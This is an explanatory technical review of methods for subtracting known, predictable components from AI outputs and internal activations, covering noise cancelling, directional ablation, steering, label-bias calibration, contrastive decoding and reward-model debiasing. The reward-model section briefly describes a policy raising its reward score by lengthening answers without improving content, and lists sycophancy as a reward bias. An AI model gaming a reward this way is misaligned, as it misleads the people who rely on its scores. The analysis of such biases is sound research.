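# Removing known, predictable components from AI outputs and internal activations

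## What it means to subtract a known component

An observer can often predict part of an AI system's outputs and internal states from something already known. This part is the known component. For example, a language model answering multiple-choice questions may favour the label "A" whatever the question. A reward model, which scores answers to train another model, may give extra points for length. A chat model may internally represent the conversation as a test. Researchers try to remove the known component, sometimes with a plain subtraction and sometimes with a small trained correction. The information or ability that should survive the removal is the wanted signal. Removing the known component without damaging the wanted signal is a difficult problem that long predates language models.

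### Adaptive noise cancelling

In 1971 and 1972 Bernard Widrow and John Kaunitz, engineers at Stanford University, developed a way to remove interference from a recording using a second recording of the interference. In one demonstration a person spoke into a microphone in a very noisy room. Another microphone stood near the loudspeaker that produced the noise, so it picked up the noise and very little speech. Engineers call this second recording the reference.

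The noise changes on its way to the speaker's microphone, arriving later, quieter and mixed with echoes, so subtracting the reference directly does not work. Instead, the noise canceller uses an adaptive filter to compute a weighted sum of the reference's most recent samples, then subtracts that sum from the speaker's recording. It adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the power (mean square) of what remains.

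That goal looks wrong, since what remains includes the speech. A line of algebra shows why it works. Write s for the speech, n for the noise at the speaker's microphone and n̂ for the filter's estimate of that noise. With E for an average over time, the power of the output is

E[(s + n − n̂)²] = E[s²] + E[(n − n̂)²] + 2·E[s·(n − n̂)]

The weights do not affect E[s²]. If the speech is uncorrelated with the noise, the last term is zero, and the only way to lower the total is to bring n̂ closer to n. The method needs no description of speech. Kaunitz also applied it to electrocardiograms of animals with transplanted hearts, in which a remnant of the original heart still produces a faint pacemaker signal beneath the donor heart's much stronger one. The reference was a recording taken across the limbs, where the donor heart's signal dominates.

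Subtracting interference works reliably only if the interference is unrelated to the wanted signal. *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (Widrow, Duvall and colleagues, 1982) shows how badly it can fail otherwise. If some of the wanted signal leaks into the reference, the filter subtracts that too and distorts the output, though a weak leak does little harm. A more severe failure can occur in an antenna that must accept everything from one chosen direction at full strength and otherwise minimises its output power. Suppose a pure tone arrives from the chosen direction and a far stronger tone of the same frequency arrives from elsewhere. The antenna meets its objective perfectly by admitting just enough of the jamming tone, in the right phase, to cancel the wanted one, which reduces the output to zero and loses the signal.

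The same paper describes how subtraction can remove wanted signal even when that signal is uncorrelated with the reference. When the reference is a pure tone, a fast-adapting filter also suppresses neighbouring frequencies in the main recording. Slower adaptation narrows the affected band until the loss is negligible.

### How much of the wanted signal a fit removes

A short derivation puts a number on the damage. Suppose an observed quantity y is the sum of a wanted signal s and a known component, a·r, where r is known and its strength a is not:

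y = s + a·r

Give all the variables a mean of zero to keep the formulas short. Least squares picks the coefficient b that makes the average of (y − b·r)² smallest, which gives

b = Cov(y, r) / Var(r) = a + Cov(s, r) / Var(r)

Subtracting b·r from y leaves the residual

e = s − [Cov(s, r) / Var(r)]·r

The unknown strength a has dropped out, so the interference is gone however strong it was. But a piece of s has gone with it, namely everything in s that r could predict. With ρ for the correlation between s and r, the variance of the residual is

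Var(e) = (1 − ρ²)·Var(s)

Subtraction leaves 91% of the wanted signal's variance at ρ = 0.3, 75% at ρ = 0.5, and only 36% at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 1, it leaves nothing. This happens with the jammed antenna because two tones of the same frequency differ only in size and phase, and an adaptive system can adjust both.

In the reward-model example, y is the score, r is the length of the answer and s is its quality. If good answers tend to be longer, a straight-line fit of score on length will include some of the effect of quality, and subtracting the fit will remove that part of s as well.

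Someone who knows a from another source can avoid this loss, because subtracting exactly a·r leaves s intact. The loss comes from estimating a on data in which s and r are correlated, so it helps to use data without s, such as the nearly s-free recording from the microphone beside the loudspeaker. An intact s still correlates with r, so anyone who sees it can partly predict r. This is fine if the goal is to recover s accurately. But if r must be unpredictable from the result, as when removing gender from a representation of a job applicant, the ρ² loss is unavoidable, however well a is estimated.

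The loss grows with the square of the correlation, so weak correlations cause little loss (1% at ρ = 0.1). Small samples can cause more. A fit with k references on n examples explains, on average, k/(n − 1) of the variance of a signal unrelated to any of them. With 50 references and 501 examples, subtracting the fit would remove an average of a tenth of the wanted signal's variance by chance.

### Activations and directions

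A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, often with thousands of entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The model uses the final state of that vector to compute its logits, one score for each possible next token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A known component is fairly easy to inspect in the logits, because each number belongs to a token, but harder to inspect in an activation, whose entries have no such labels.

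Researchers look for a direction, a unit vector v in activation space along which some property varies. The dot product h·v measures how much of the property is present in an activation h. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means, which takes the average activation on examples with the property and subtracts the average on examples without it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used estimator. Another way is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the property from activations, and use its weights, scaled to length one, as the direction.

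The difference of means and the probe can give nearly the same direction. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used both to find a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, from template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives. The two directions had a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction had a cosine of 0.005 with either.

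Sentiment may be an easy case. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged activations over about fifty short texts for each of nine emotion categories and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. In Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, that direction separated positive from negative sentences nearly as well as a probe trained on 6,920 labels. The same method performed at or barely above chance in seven tests on categorical concepts, such as classes of object. Finding a good direction for one property is therefore weak evidence that another property has one.

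A difference of means also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the positive reviews are longer, the "sentiment" direction will partly encode length. Sparse autoencoders may avoid this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary, many of them interpretable. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) explains that the encoder turns the activation into a long vector of mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that vector. Each dictionary entry in the decoder is a candidate direction. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) selects the features whose average activity rises most between a neutral corpus and one that shows the behaviour, and builds a direction from them. This direction is expected to be less entangled with unrelated attributes,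 but that has not been confirmed. Radwan cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which simple supervised probes steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did.

### Three operations on one vector

Once we know a component's direction, "subtraction" can mean several different operations. In a toy example, an input has activation h = (3, 4) and the component's direction is v = (1, 0), so the first number is the amount of the known component. That amount averages 2 over a dataset. A second input, with activation (7, 1), shows how the operations affect differences between inputs.

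| Operation | Formula | Result for (3, 4) | Result for (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h − (h·v)v | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Mean replacement | h − (h·v − 2)v | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |
| Steering with −5v | h − 5v | (−2, 4) | (2, 1) |

Directional ablation removes however much of the component is present. Radwan applies it at every layer and token position, which stops a later layer from writing the component back. Mean replacement sets the amount to its mean instead of zero. This is often milder, since later layers may rarely or never receive a value of zero. *LEACE* (2023) derives the least-distorting linear eraser, which likewise subtracts only deviations from the mean.

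Steering adds or subtracts a fixed vector while the model runs, regardless of how much of the component each input has. In the toy case, this subtracts too much from (3, 4) and leaves it with a negative amount of the component, which may have the effect of the opposite property in the rest of the network. Steering can change what a model does, but it doesn't erase information from the layer where it acts. The two inputs still differ by 4 along v after the subtraction, so a linear probe can detect the property as well as before once its threshold is shifted.

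In the toy example, the second coordinate is at right angles to v, so none of the three operations changes it, but real directions overlap. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculate the effect of this overlap for two features, A and B, whose unit directions have a cosine of ρ. Directional ablation of B leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of A's direction. This is the least-squares loss again, with a cosine in place of a correlation. A linear map that projects at an oblique angle can preserve A completely, but the drawback grows as the two directions get closer.

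### What a learned intervention adds

All these operations compute a direction from the statistics of activations and then apply a formula. With a learned intervention, training adjusts the parameters towards a stated goal, just as the noise canceller adjusts its weights to reduce its output power. That goal can be a change in the model's behaviour, which plays no part in calculating a difference of means.

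Tigges and colleagues compared the two approaches in Pythia 1.4B, another small open model. They took pairs of review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation along a chosen direction. Swapping along the difference of means reversed the model's answer on 17.4% of phrases from real reviews, compared with 53.5% for a direction trained to change the answer and 0.6% for a random direction. Training two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the 53.5% figure to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively, while results on the template sentences stayed about as good, which looks like overfitting to the templates.

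Learning can also get around the geometric limit on linear removal, though the way it does so calls for suspicion. Samanta and colleagues built tiny networks that compress sixteen features into four numbers and then reconstruct them, with features A and B in exactly opposite directions. They scored detection of B by the chance that an input containing B receives a higher output than one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Removing B's direction cut this score from 0.85 to 0.50 but raised the reconstruction error for A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output stage not to reconstruct B also cut the score to 0.50, without changing A's error.

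The trained version had hidden B without deleting it. When the researchers reset one trained constant in the output stage to its earlier value, the score for B rose again to 0.82. They had frozen the part of the network that forms the compressed representation, so B was bound to survive there. When they let that part train too, at full speed, the same reset recovered nothing. So a learned intervention can preserve the wanted signal where a projection cannot, but its success at the output is weak evidence of what remains inside the network.

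### Three questions for every case

The usual way to check whether a component is gone is to train a new probe on the altered activations, and the probe must be tested on new data. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which studies the failures of medical language models, removed three directions out of 4,096 dimensions and saw a classifier's accuracy fall from 51.4% to 25.8%. Removing random directions had no effect. But when the directions came from one part of the data and the evaluation used another, the fall shrank to 0.2 percentage points, so the original fall mostly reflected the classifier's overfitting. Even if a probe fails on new data, the component may still be present in a form that the probe cannot detect. In some of the networks of Samanta and colleagues, more flexible predictors still found traces of B.

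Subtracting a component should leave the wanted signal intact, and any loss or change in behaviour beyond the intended one is collateral damage. Given the 1 − ρ² formula, the first place to look for it is in abilities whose directions overlap with the removed one. In the medical study, for example, the direction for one type of failure overlapped heavily with the direction that separated correct from incorrect reasoning, and steering along the shared part made performance 12.1 points worse. Testing only on unrelated tasks could easily miss such damage.

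A random control repeats the intervention with an unrelated vector to show the effect of disturbance alone. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared an unaltered Llama 3.3 70B with two altered versions, one with a fitted direction ablated and the other with a random direction of equal length ablated. Ablating the fitted direction cut the behaviour under study by more than half, while ablating the random one changed nothing. Radwan reports the same pattern for sentiment. Ablating his direction lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama 3 8B and by 37.2 points in Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, while ablating random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average in any model.

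These controls are weaker than they look. Radwan drew only three random directions per model, too few to estimate how much random results vary. More importantly, ablation removes only what lies along the vector, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it barely disturbs the model. Steering allows a fairer comparison, because adding a vector of a given length changes the activation by that length in any direction, and random vectors then have visible effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories written by the open model OLMo, and a random vector shifted the targeted outcome by −6.6 points at one strength and by −7.8 at double that strength. The fitted direction still moved the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, but a comparison with no steering would have attributed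 part of the effect of disturbing the activation to the fitted direction.

Better controls keep more of the original intervention and scramble only its meaning. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three: fully random directions, which preserve only the length; random directions within the eight dimensions where activations vary most; and a difference of means in which each example pair gets a random sign. The random signs are meant to break the link with the label while keeping the same examples and procedure, but the resulting vector can still partly line up with the real one. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) goes further by matching its random vectors to the real one on how much they disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts.

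## Correcting a model's answer probabilities for a fixed bias

The first case is a language model's bias toward certain answers. Suppose a user asks a language model whether a film review is positive or negative and compares the probabilities of the words "Positive" and "Negative". These probabilities depend on the review, but also on the wording of the prompt and how common the two words are. The combined effect of wording and word frequency is often large enough to decide the answer.

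### Where the preference comes from

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the question. Reordering one set of four example film reviews changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%.

They traced this instability to three causes. GPT-3 favours labels that are frequent among the examples. It also favours labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive examples were followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were "Negative". Finally, it favours words that are common in its training text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

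The combined effect is usually a simple shift in the probabilities. For one sentiment prompt, raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. The model had separated good reviews from bad ones quite well, and only the cut-off was wrong.

### Dividing out the answer to an empty question

Finding the right cut-off normally requires labelled data, but contextual calibration, the method Zhao and colleagues proposed, needs none. It replaces the review with a content-free input such as "N/A", keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and records the label probabilities. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but in their example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The method then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free input, and picks the label with the largest result.

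Suppose the content-free input gives (0.7, 0.3) for (Positive, Negative) and a real review gives (0.6, 0.4). Dividing the review's probabilities by the content-free ones gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.333. Rescaled to sum to one, these become about (0.39, 0.61), so the answer changes to "Negative". The model gives "Positive" 0.7 when there is no review at all, so a probability of 0.6 doesn't support that label.

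In logarithms the division is a subtraction:

log p(label | question) − log p(label | content-free input)

In the example, the log-odds of "Positive" against "Negative" are 0.41 for the review and 0.85 for the empty input, "N/A". Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.44. Because the method measures the bias separately, it avoids the loss that comes with a least-squares fit. It works only if "N/A" triggers the same bias as a real question.

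Zhao and colleagues originally reported large gains from calibration. They tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3, with 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters. Without any solved examples, calibration raised the largest model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14-topic task. Calibration did little where the model was already accurate. With eight examples, the largest model's accuracy on film reviews went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

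Accuracy also depended on the choice of content-free input. In one film-review test, it rose from 66.5% to 74.2% with "N/A", to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man". These inputs would all give the same correction if they measured only the bias, so some of them must also measure something else.

### When the empty question is not neutral

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task on which the content-free input fails badly. The model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match, which pushes the model towards "yes". Contextual calibration therefore corrects for a preference that real items do not trigger, and the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9% as a result.

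Zhou and colleagues' alternative, batch calibration, uses the average output over a batch of real, unlabelled questions as the reference. It reached 82.5% on the same task. Averaged over 13 tasks, PaLM 2-S scored 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. But batch calibration lowered the larger PaLM 2-L's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points on three of the tasks. When Zhou and colleagues used labelled data to learn how much of the estimated bias to subtract, PaLM 2-S gained about another point on average.

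Contextual calibration fails in a different way when labels span several tokens. The probability of such a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long labels get tiny probabilities, even on empty inputs. Dividing by these empty-input probabilities inflates the long labels' scores. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) measured the effect on eight datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally. Contextual calibration cut the average score from 54.2 to 15.4. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities before dividing raised it to 63.5, but this version still scored lower than no correction on the two datasets with the fewest labels, for example 78.0 against 83.8 on news topics.

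*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that with two labels, all these methods amount to the same rule, which predicts "Positive" when the log-odds exceed a constant. The methods differ only in how they estimate the constant. None of them can change how the inputs rank by log-odds, so if a bad review has higher log-odds for "Positive" than a good one, it still does after the correction.

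The constant can also be hard to estimate. *TriCalRAG* (2026) tested two open models on computer logs, half of them anomalous, in 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. In 11 combinations the predictions were lopsided, with the model flagging more than 85% or fewer than 15% of the logs. There were 10 lopsided combinations after contextual calibration and 12 after batch calibration. Almost any set of scores has a cut-off that would balance the predictions, so the estimates must have been wrong. Batch calibration puts the cut-off at the average score, which balances the predictions only if about half the scores lie on each side of it. Showing the model three similar, already solved incidents worked better. None of the eight combinations with such examples was lopsided before correction, and contextual calibration made two of them lopsided.

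### RBCorr: measuring the bias on balanced questions

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, estimate the constant from real questions whose correct answers are known. They draw a small calibration set in which every answer is correct equally often, compute the average log-probability of each answer option over that set, and subtract it from the option's log-probability on every other question:

corrected score = log p(option | question) − average of log p(option | calibration question)

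Each answer should be correct equally often in the calibration questions. If "Yes" were correct for 80% of them, its average would be high partly because the model had answered well, and the subtraction would remove this effect along with the bias. The method therefore needs labelled questions, though 100 were generally enough for stable results.

The tests covered 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. The questions came in three forms: yes-no questions on arithmetic, reading comprehension and general knowledge; three-option questions on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither; and four-option questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Bhatt and Ivanova measured bias by comparing how often the model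 gave each answer with how often that answer was correct. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between these frequencies and is 0 when they match. On a yes-no test where both answers are equally common, a distance of 0.41 means the model gave the same answer 91% of the time.

The uncorrected models leaned towards "No" on yes-no questions and towards one of the three options on sentence pairs. Larger and instruction-tuned models were usually less biased. The table gives results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points.

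| Test | Accuracy before | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr | Bias before and after RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes-no | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 | 0.203 → 0.009 |
| Reading comprehension, yes-no | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 | 0.410 → 0.009 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), 3 options | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 | 0.333 → 0.111 |
| MMLU science and technology, 4 options | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.146 → 0.038 |
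| MMLU social science, 4 options | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.038 → 0.078 |

RBCorr did best on most of the two- and three-option tests, though batch calibration was usually close. The instruction-tuned version of the same model had less room to improve. Its reading comprehension score rose 2.1 points from 86.6%.

Reducing bias does not always make answers more accurate. On the science questions, RBCorr removed about three quarters of the measured bias but barely changed accuracy. On the SNLI sentence pairs, contextual calibration raised accuracy twice as much as RBCorr while removing far less bias. On social science, the bias was so small that the correction doubled it, probably because the error in estimating the bias was larger than the bias itself.

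The correction also transfers poorly. Bhatt and Ivanova took the averages from one setting and applied them in another, changing only the dataset, the model or the prompt format. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Transfers succeeded in 22% of pairs across datasets and in 10% across models and across prompts. A bias towards "No" therefore belongs to a particular combination of model, prompt and kind of question, not to the model alone, and users have to measure it again whenever one of these changes.

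### One correction for every step of a longer text

All these corrections act on a single answer. In a longer text, the model chooses a token at each step, and the simplest extension is to add the same correction vector to the logits every time. Many model providers let users do this without access to the model's weights. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, worked out when one such vector is enough.

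They start from a reward r, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The goal is the model with the highest average reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for departing from the original model. Take a prefix, meaning the prompt and everything written so far, and a candidate next token y. Let Z(prefix, y) be the average of exp(r/τ) over all the ways the original model might continue after y. The ideal next-token probabilities are then proportional to

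p(y | prefix) · Z(prefix, y)

so the ideal correction to the logits is log Z(prefix, y). It is large for tokens that tend to lead to high rewards.

This correction generally changes with the prefix. But adding one constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that is the only change that does. A fixed vector δ is therefore exactly right if, and only if,

log Z(prefix, y) = δ(y) + c(prefix)

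for every prefix and token. The constant c may vary, but the differences between tokens must stay the same. With three tokens, ideal corrections of (2, 0, −1) after one prefix and (5, 3, 2) after another satisfy the condition, since they differ by 3 throughout. If the second were (−1, 0, 2), no single vector would be right after both. By the same reasoning, contextual calibration is exact only if the bias is the same for every question.

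When the condition holds only roughly, let ε be the largest distance, over all prefixes, between the ideal correction and the nearest vector of the form δ + c. For rewards between 0 and R and texts of T tokens, Cohen and colleagues prove that

gain in average reward ≥ (V/R)·(1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R·ε·√(T/8)

where V is the variance of the reward under the original model, averaged over prompts. The last term is the cost of using one fixed vector. It grows in proportion to ε and with the square root of the length, so a text four times as long doubles it. With R = 1 and T = 800 it equals 10ε. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.025. That is a very strict demand on a vector with over 100,000 entries, though it is a worst-case bound and a vector can help without meeting it.

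In practice the vector helped a little. It raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so this was three more correct answers. The learned vector mostly raised the probability of stop markers and the formatting of finished solutions, and made the model less likely to begin a new question or drift into a lesson. This correction is useful after almost any prefix, as the condition requires, but it could not help the model choose which theorem to use.

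A second experiment tested training for shorter answers. The fixed vector cut Llama's average answer length from 941 to 864 tokens, whereas fine-tuning, which can respond to context, cut it to 466.

### Contrastive decoding: a reference that changes with the input

Contrastive decoding computes a new correction at every step. It runs a reference model on the same text and subtracts some of its logits:

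new logit = (1 + α)·(main logit) − α·(reference logit)

The user chooses the strength α. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) traces the text-based methods to 2023 work by Li and colleagues, which used a smaller, weaker model as the reference. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the weak model captures generic patterns, such as common words and repetition.

The reference can also be the same model run without the evidence. In context-aware decoding, the main run is given a document and a question, and the reference run is given only the question. If the document gives a newer answer than the one the model learned in training, the reference run assigns more probability to the old answer, so the subtraction weakens that answer. These methods require a second model run at each step. *Thinking by Subtraction* reduces this extra computation by applying the contrast only at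 tokens where the model is uncertain.

The method also needs a plausibility constraint, which admits only tokens whose probability reaches a set fraction of the main model's highest token probability. Li and colleagues originally ranked tokens only by the difference in log-probability. Without the constraint, a token with a probability of 0.0001 in the main model and 0.0000001 in the reference would rank above one with 0.5 and 0.1, because its ratio is 1,000 instead of 5. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the constraint as part of the method for this reason.

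*EpiCoDe* (2025) offers a way to see when the subtraction helps. Suppose each model's logits equal those of an ideal model plus a random error. Since the coefficients 1 + α and −α add up to one, the ideal part survives intact and only the errors change. If the reference model's errors are k times as large as the main model's and have a correlation of ρ with them, the variance of the combined error, relative to the main model's own, is

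(1 + α)² + α²k² − 2α(1 + α)kρ

For α = 0.5 and k = 2 this equals 3.25 − 3ρ. The subtraction more than triples the variance when the errors are uncorrelated, and reduces it only when their correlation exceeds 0.75. A weak model that makes different mistakes only adds noise, just as the microphone beside the loudspeaker helps only if it picks up the same disturbance as the main recording.

A fine-tuned model and its base model share most of what they have learned. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) subtracts the base model's contribution from that of a version fine-tuned on a narrow topic. What remains is mostly the effect of the fine-tuning, and it was clear enough to recover, word for word, facts that the researchers had implanted.

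Results are weaker for models that describe images. The reference run typically gets a distorted image, and the subtraction is meant to suppress objects that the model tends to name regardless of what the image shows. *CONCOR* (2026) points out that subtraction favours a correct token over a hallucinated one only if distorting the image lowers the correct token's logit more, which is not guaranteed. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examined models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. It cites earlier work that found the reported gains on POPE misleading, and shows that the subtraction pushes some hallucinated answers further towards "Yes".

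### When the true labels are not equally common

A model's preference for one label is sometimes correct. If nine out of ten reviews on a site are positive, a preference for "Positive" is useful information, and a correction that removes the preference discards that information.

If the content-free probabilities are taken as the label frequencies implicit in the model's answers, the correction under Bayes' rule is to divide the answer probabilities by them and then multiply by the true frequencies. Contextual calibration leaves out the multiplication, which amounts to treating all labels as equally common. In the earlier example, it changed (0.6, 0.4) to (0.39, 0.61). With true frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the full formula gives about (0.85, 0.15), so calibration changed the answer from "Positive", which was the better one.

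The objection is therefore sound, and the published results do little to address it. Bhatt and Ivanova used only test sets in which every answer was equally common. Scores that average over classes also hide the problem. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (2020) includes a proof that such scores implicitly favour equal label frequencies, whatever the real frequencies are.

If the true frequencies are known, the remedy is easy: add their logarithms to the corrected scores. This works well with RBCorr, because its balanced calibration set keeps the true frequencies out of the bias estimate. It is a poor fit for batch calibration, since an average over mostly positive reviews mixes the model's bias with the real surplus of positive reviews. Estimating the frequencies without labels is harder. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) names the assumption of equal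 frequencies as its main limitation and reports that attempts to estimate the true frequencies gave no consistent results.

*Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with class names. CLIP gives some classes too little probability because of their names, such as an aircraft type listed without its manufacturer. Other classes get little probability because they are rare. Both causes shift a class's logit by a constant, so they cannot be distinguished from the logits alone.

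The test therefore uses the images. It first adjusts the predictions so that all classes are equally common, then lets groups of similar images revise one another's labels. If the resulting class frequencies are closer to CLIP's original ones than to equal ones, the method treats the imbalance as real and keeps the original predictions. Otherwise it keeps the balanced ones. The full method had the best average accuracy among those trained without labels in all 18 settings tested, though other parts of it contributed to that. Because the test makes one choice for all classes, either option leaves some error when a dataset has both badly named and truly rare classes.

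## Removing length and other biases from reward models

A bias in a reward model can spread to other models trained on its scores, whereas a label bias affects the answers of one model. A reward model learns to score answers by training on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model called the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use of the reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

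The best-known bias is towards length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores of 4,000 answers against their lengths and shows a strong correlation. The human comparisons may be part of the cause, since *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that people may unconsciously assume a longer answer is more complete. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) points out that such a bias does no harm until someone optimises against it. A policy directly controls the length of its answers, so it can raise its score by changing the length without improving the content.

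### Five biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five open reward models for five biases: length, a penalty for expressing uncertainty, the position of the answer in a list, agreement with the user (sycophancy), and the writing style of particular language models. Three of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B and DeBERTa, which dates from 2023.

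For each bias they tried to remove, they wrote pairs of answers that differed in the biased property and took the difference of means. The activations came from the final layer at the last token, just before the reward head, the part that turns an activation into a score. With p for the resulting unit direction, the intervention is

h′ = h − α(h·p)p

At α = 1 this is directional ablation. At 0.5 it removes half of the component, and at 1.5 it reverses the component's sign and halves its size. Fein and colleagues used α = 1 everywhere except in an experiment on stated confidence.

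If the reward head is linear, with score = w·h + b, the effect on the score is easy to write down:

new score = old score − α(w·p)(h·p)

There are no later layers, so all of the method's benefit and damage comes from this one term. The method is effectively a score correction that measures the bias from the activation, whereas a length penalty uses the word count.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words), and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). The length direction was the mean of the verbose answers minus the mean of the concise correct ones. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the length direction was removed.

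| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems, and its 83.7% came from length alone. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to stop them from rewarding verbosity, and the models now sometimes score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length bias nearly closed the gap for three of the four but did little for Skywork-Llama-8B.

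The uncertainty direction came from comparing answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with plain statements of the same answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average before removal and by close to zero afterwards. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% on questions it got wrong. After removal, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so its scoring of hedged answers now depended on whether it got the question right. However, it also scored the hedged version higher about a third of the time even when it ranked the right answer first.

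Removing position bias required one direction for each of the options A to D. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer through the four positions and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across them. On mathematics questions, removing the directions cut this standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but barely changed it for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 7.6 to 7.7.

### How much to subtract

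In the confidence experiment, the known component and the wanted signal overlap. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the correct answer and noted which version the reward model scored highest. They then correlated this preference with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. A high correlation means the model rewards confidence mainly on questions it can judge.

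| Reward model | Unmodified | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for both Skywork-Qwen models and raised the larger one's above 0.350, the correlation of the best unmodified model, Skywork-Llama-8B. It cut Skywork-Llama-8B's own correlation by nearly two thirds, because the direction carries useful information in a model that already rewards confidence when it is warranted. Half strength was better for AllenAI-Llama-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change from 0.350 to 0.353 is well within the margin of error, so no strength clearly helped it.

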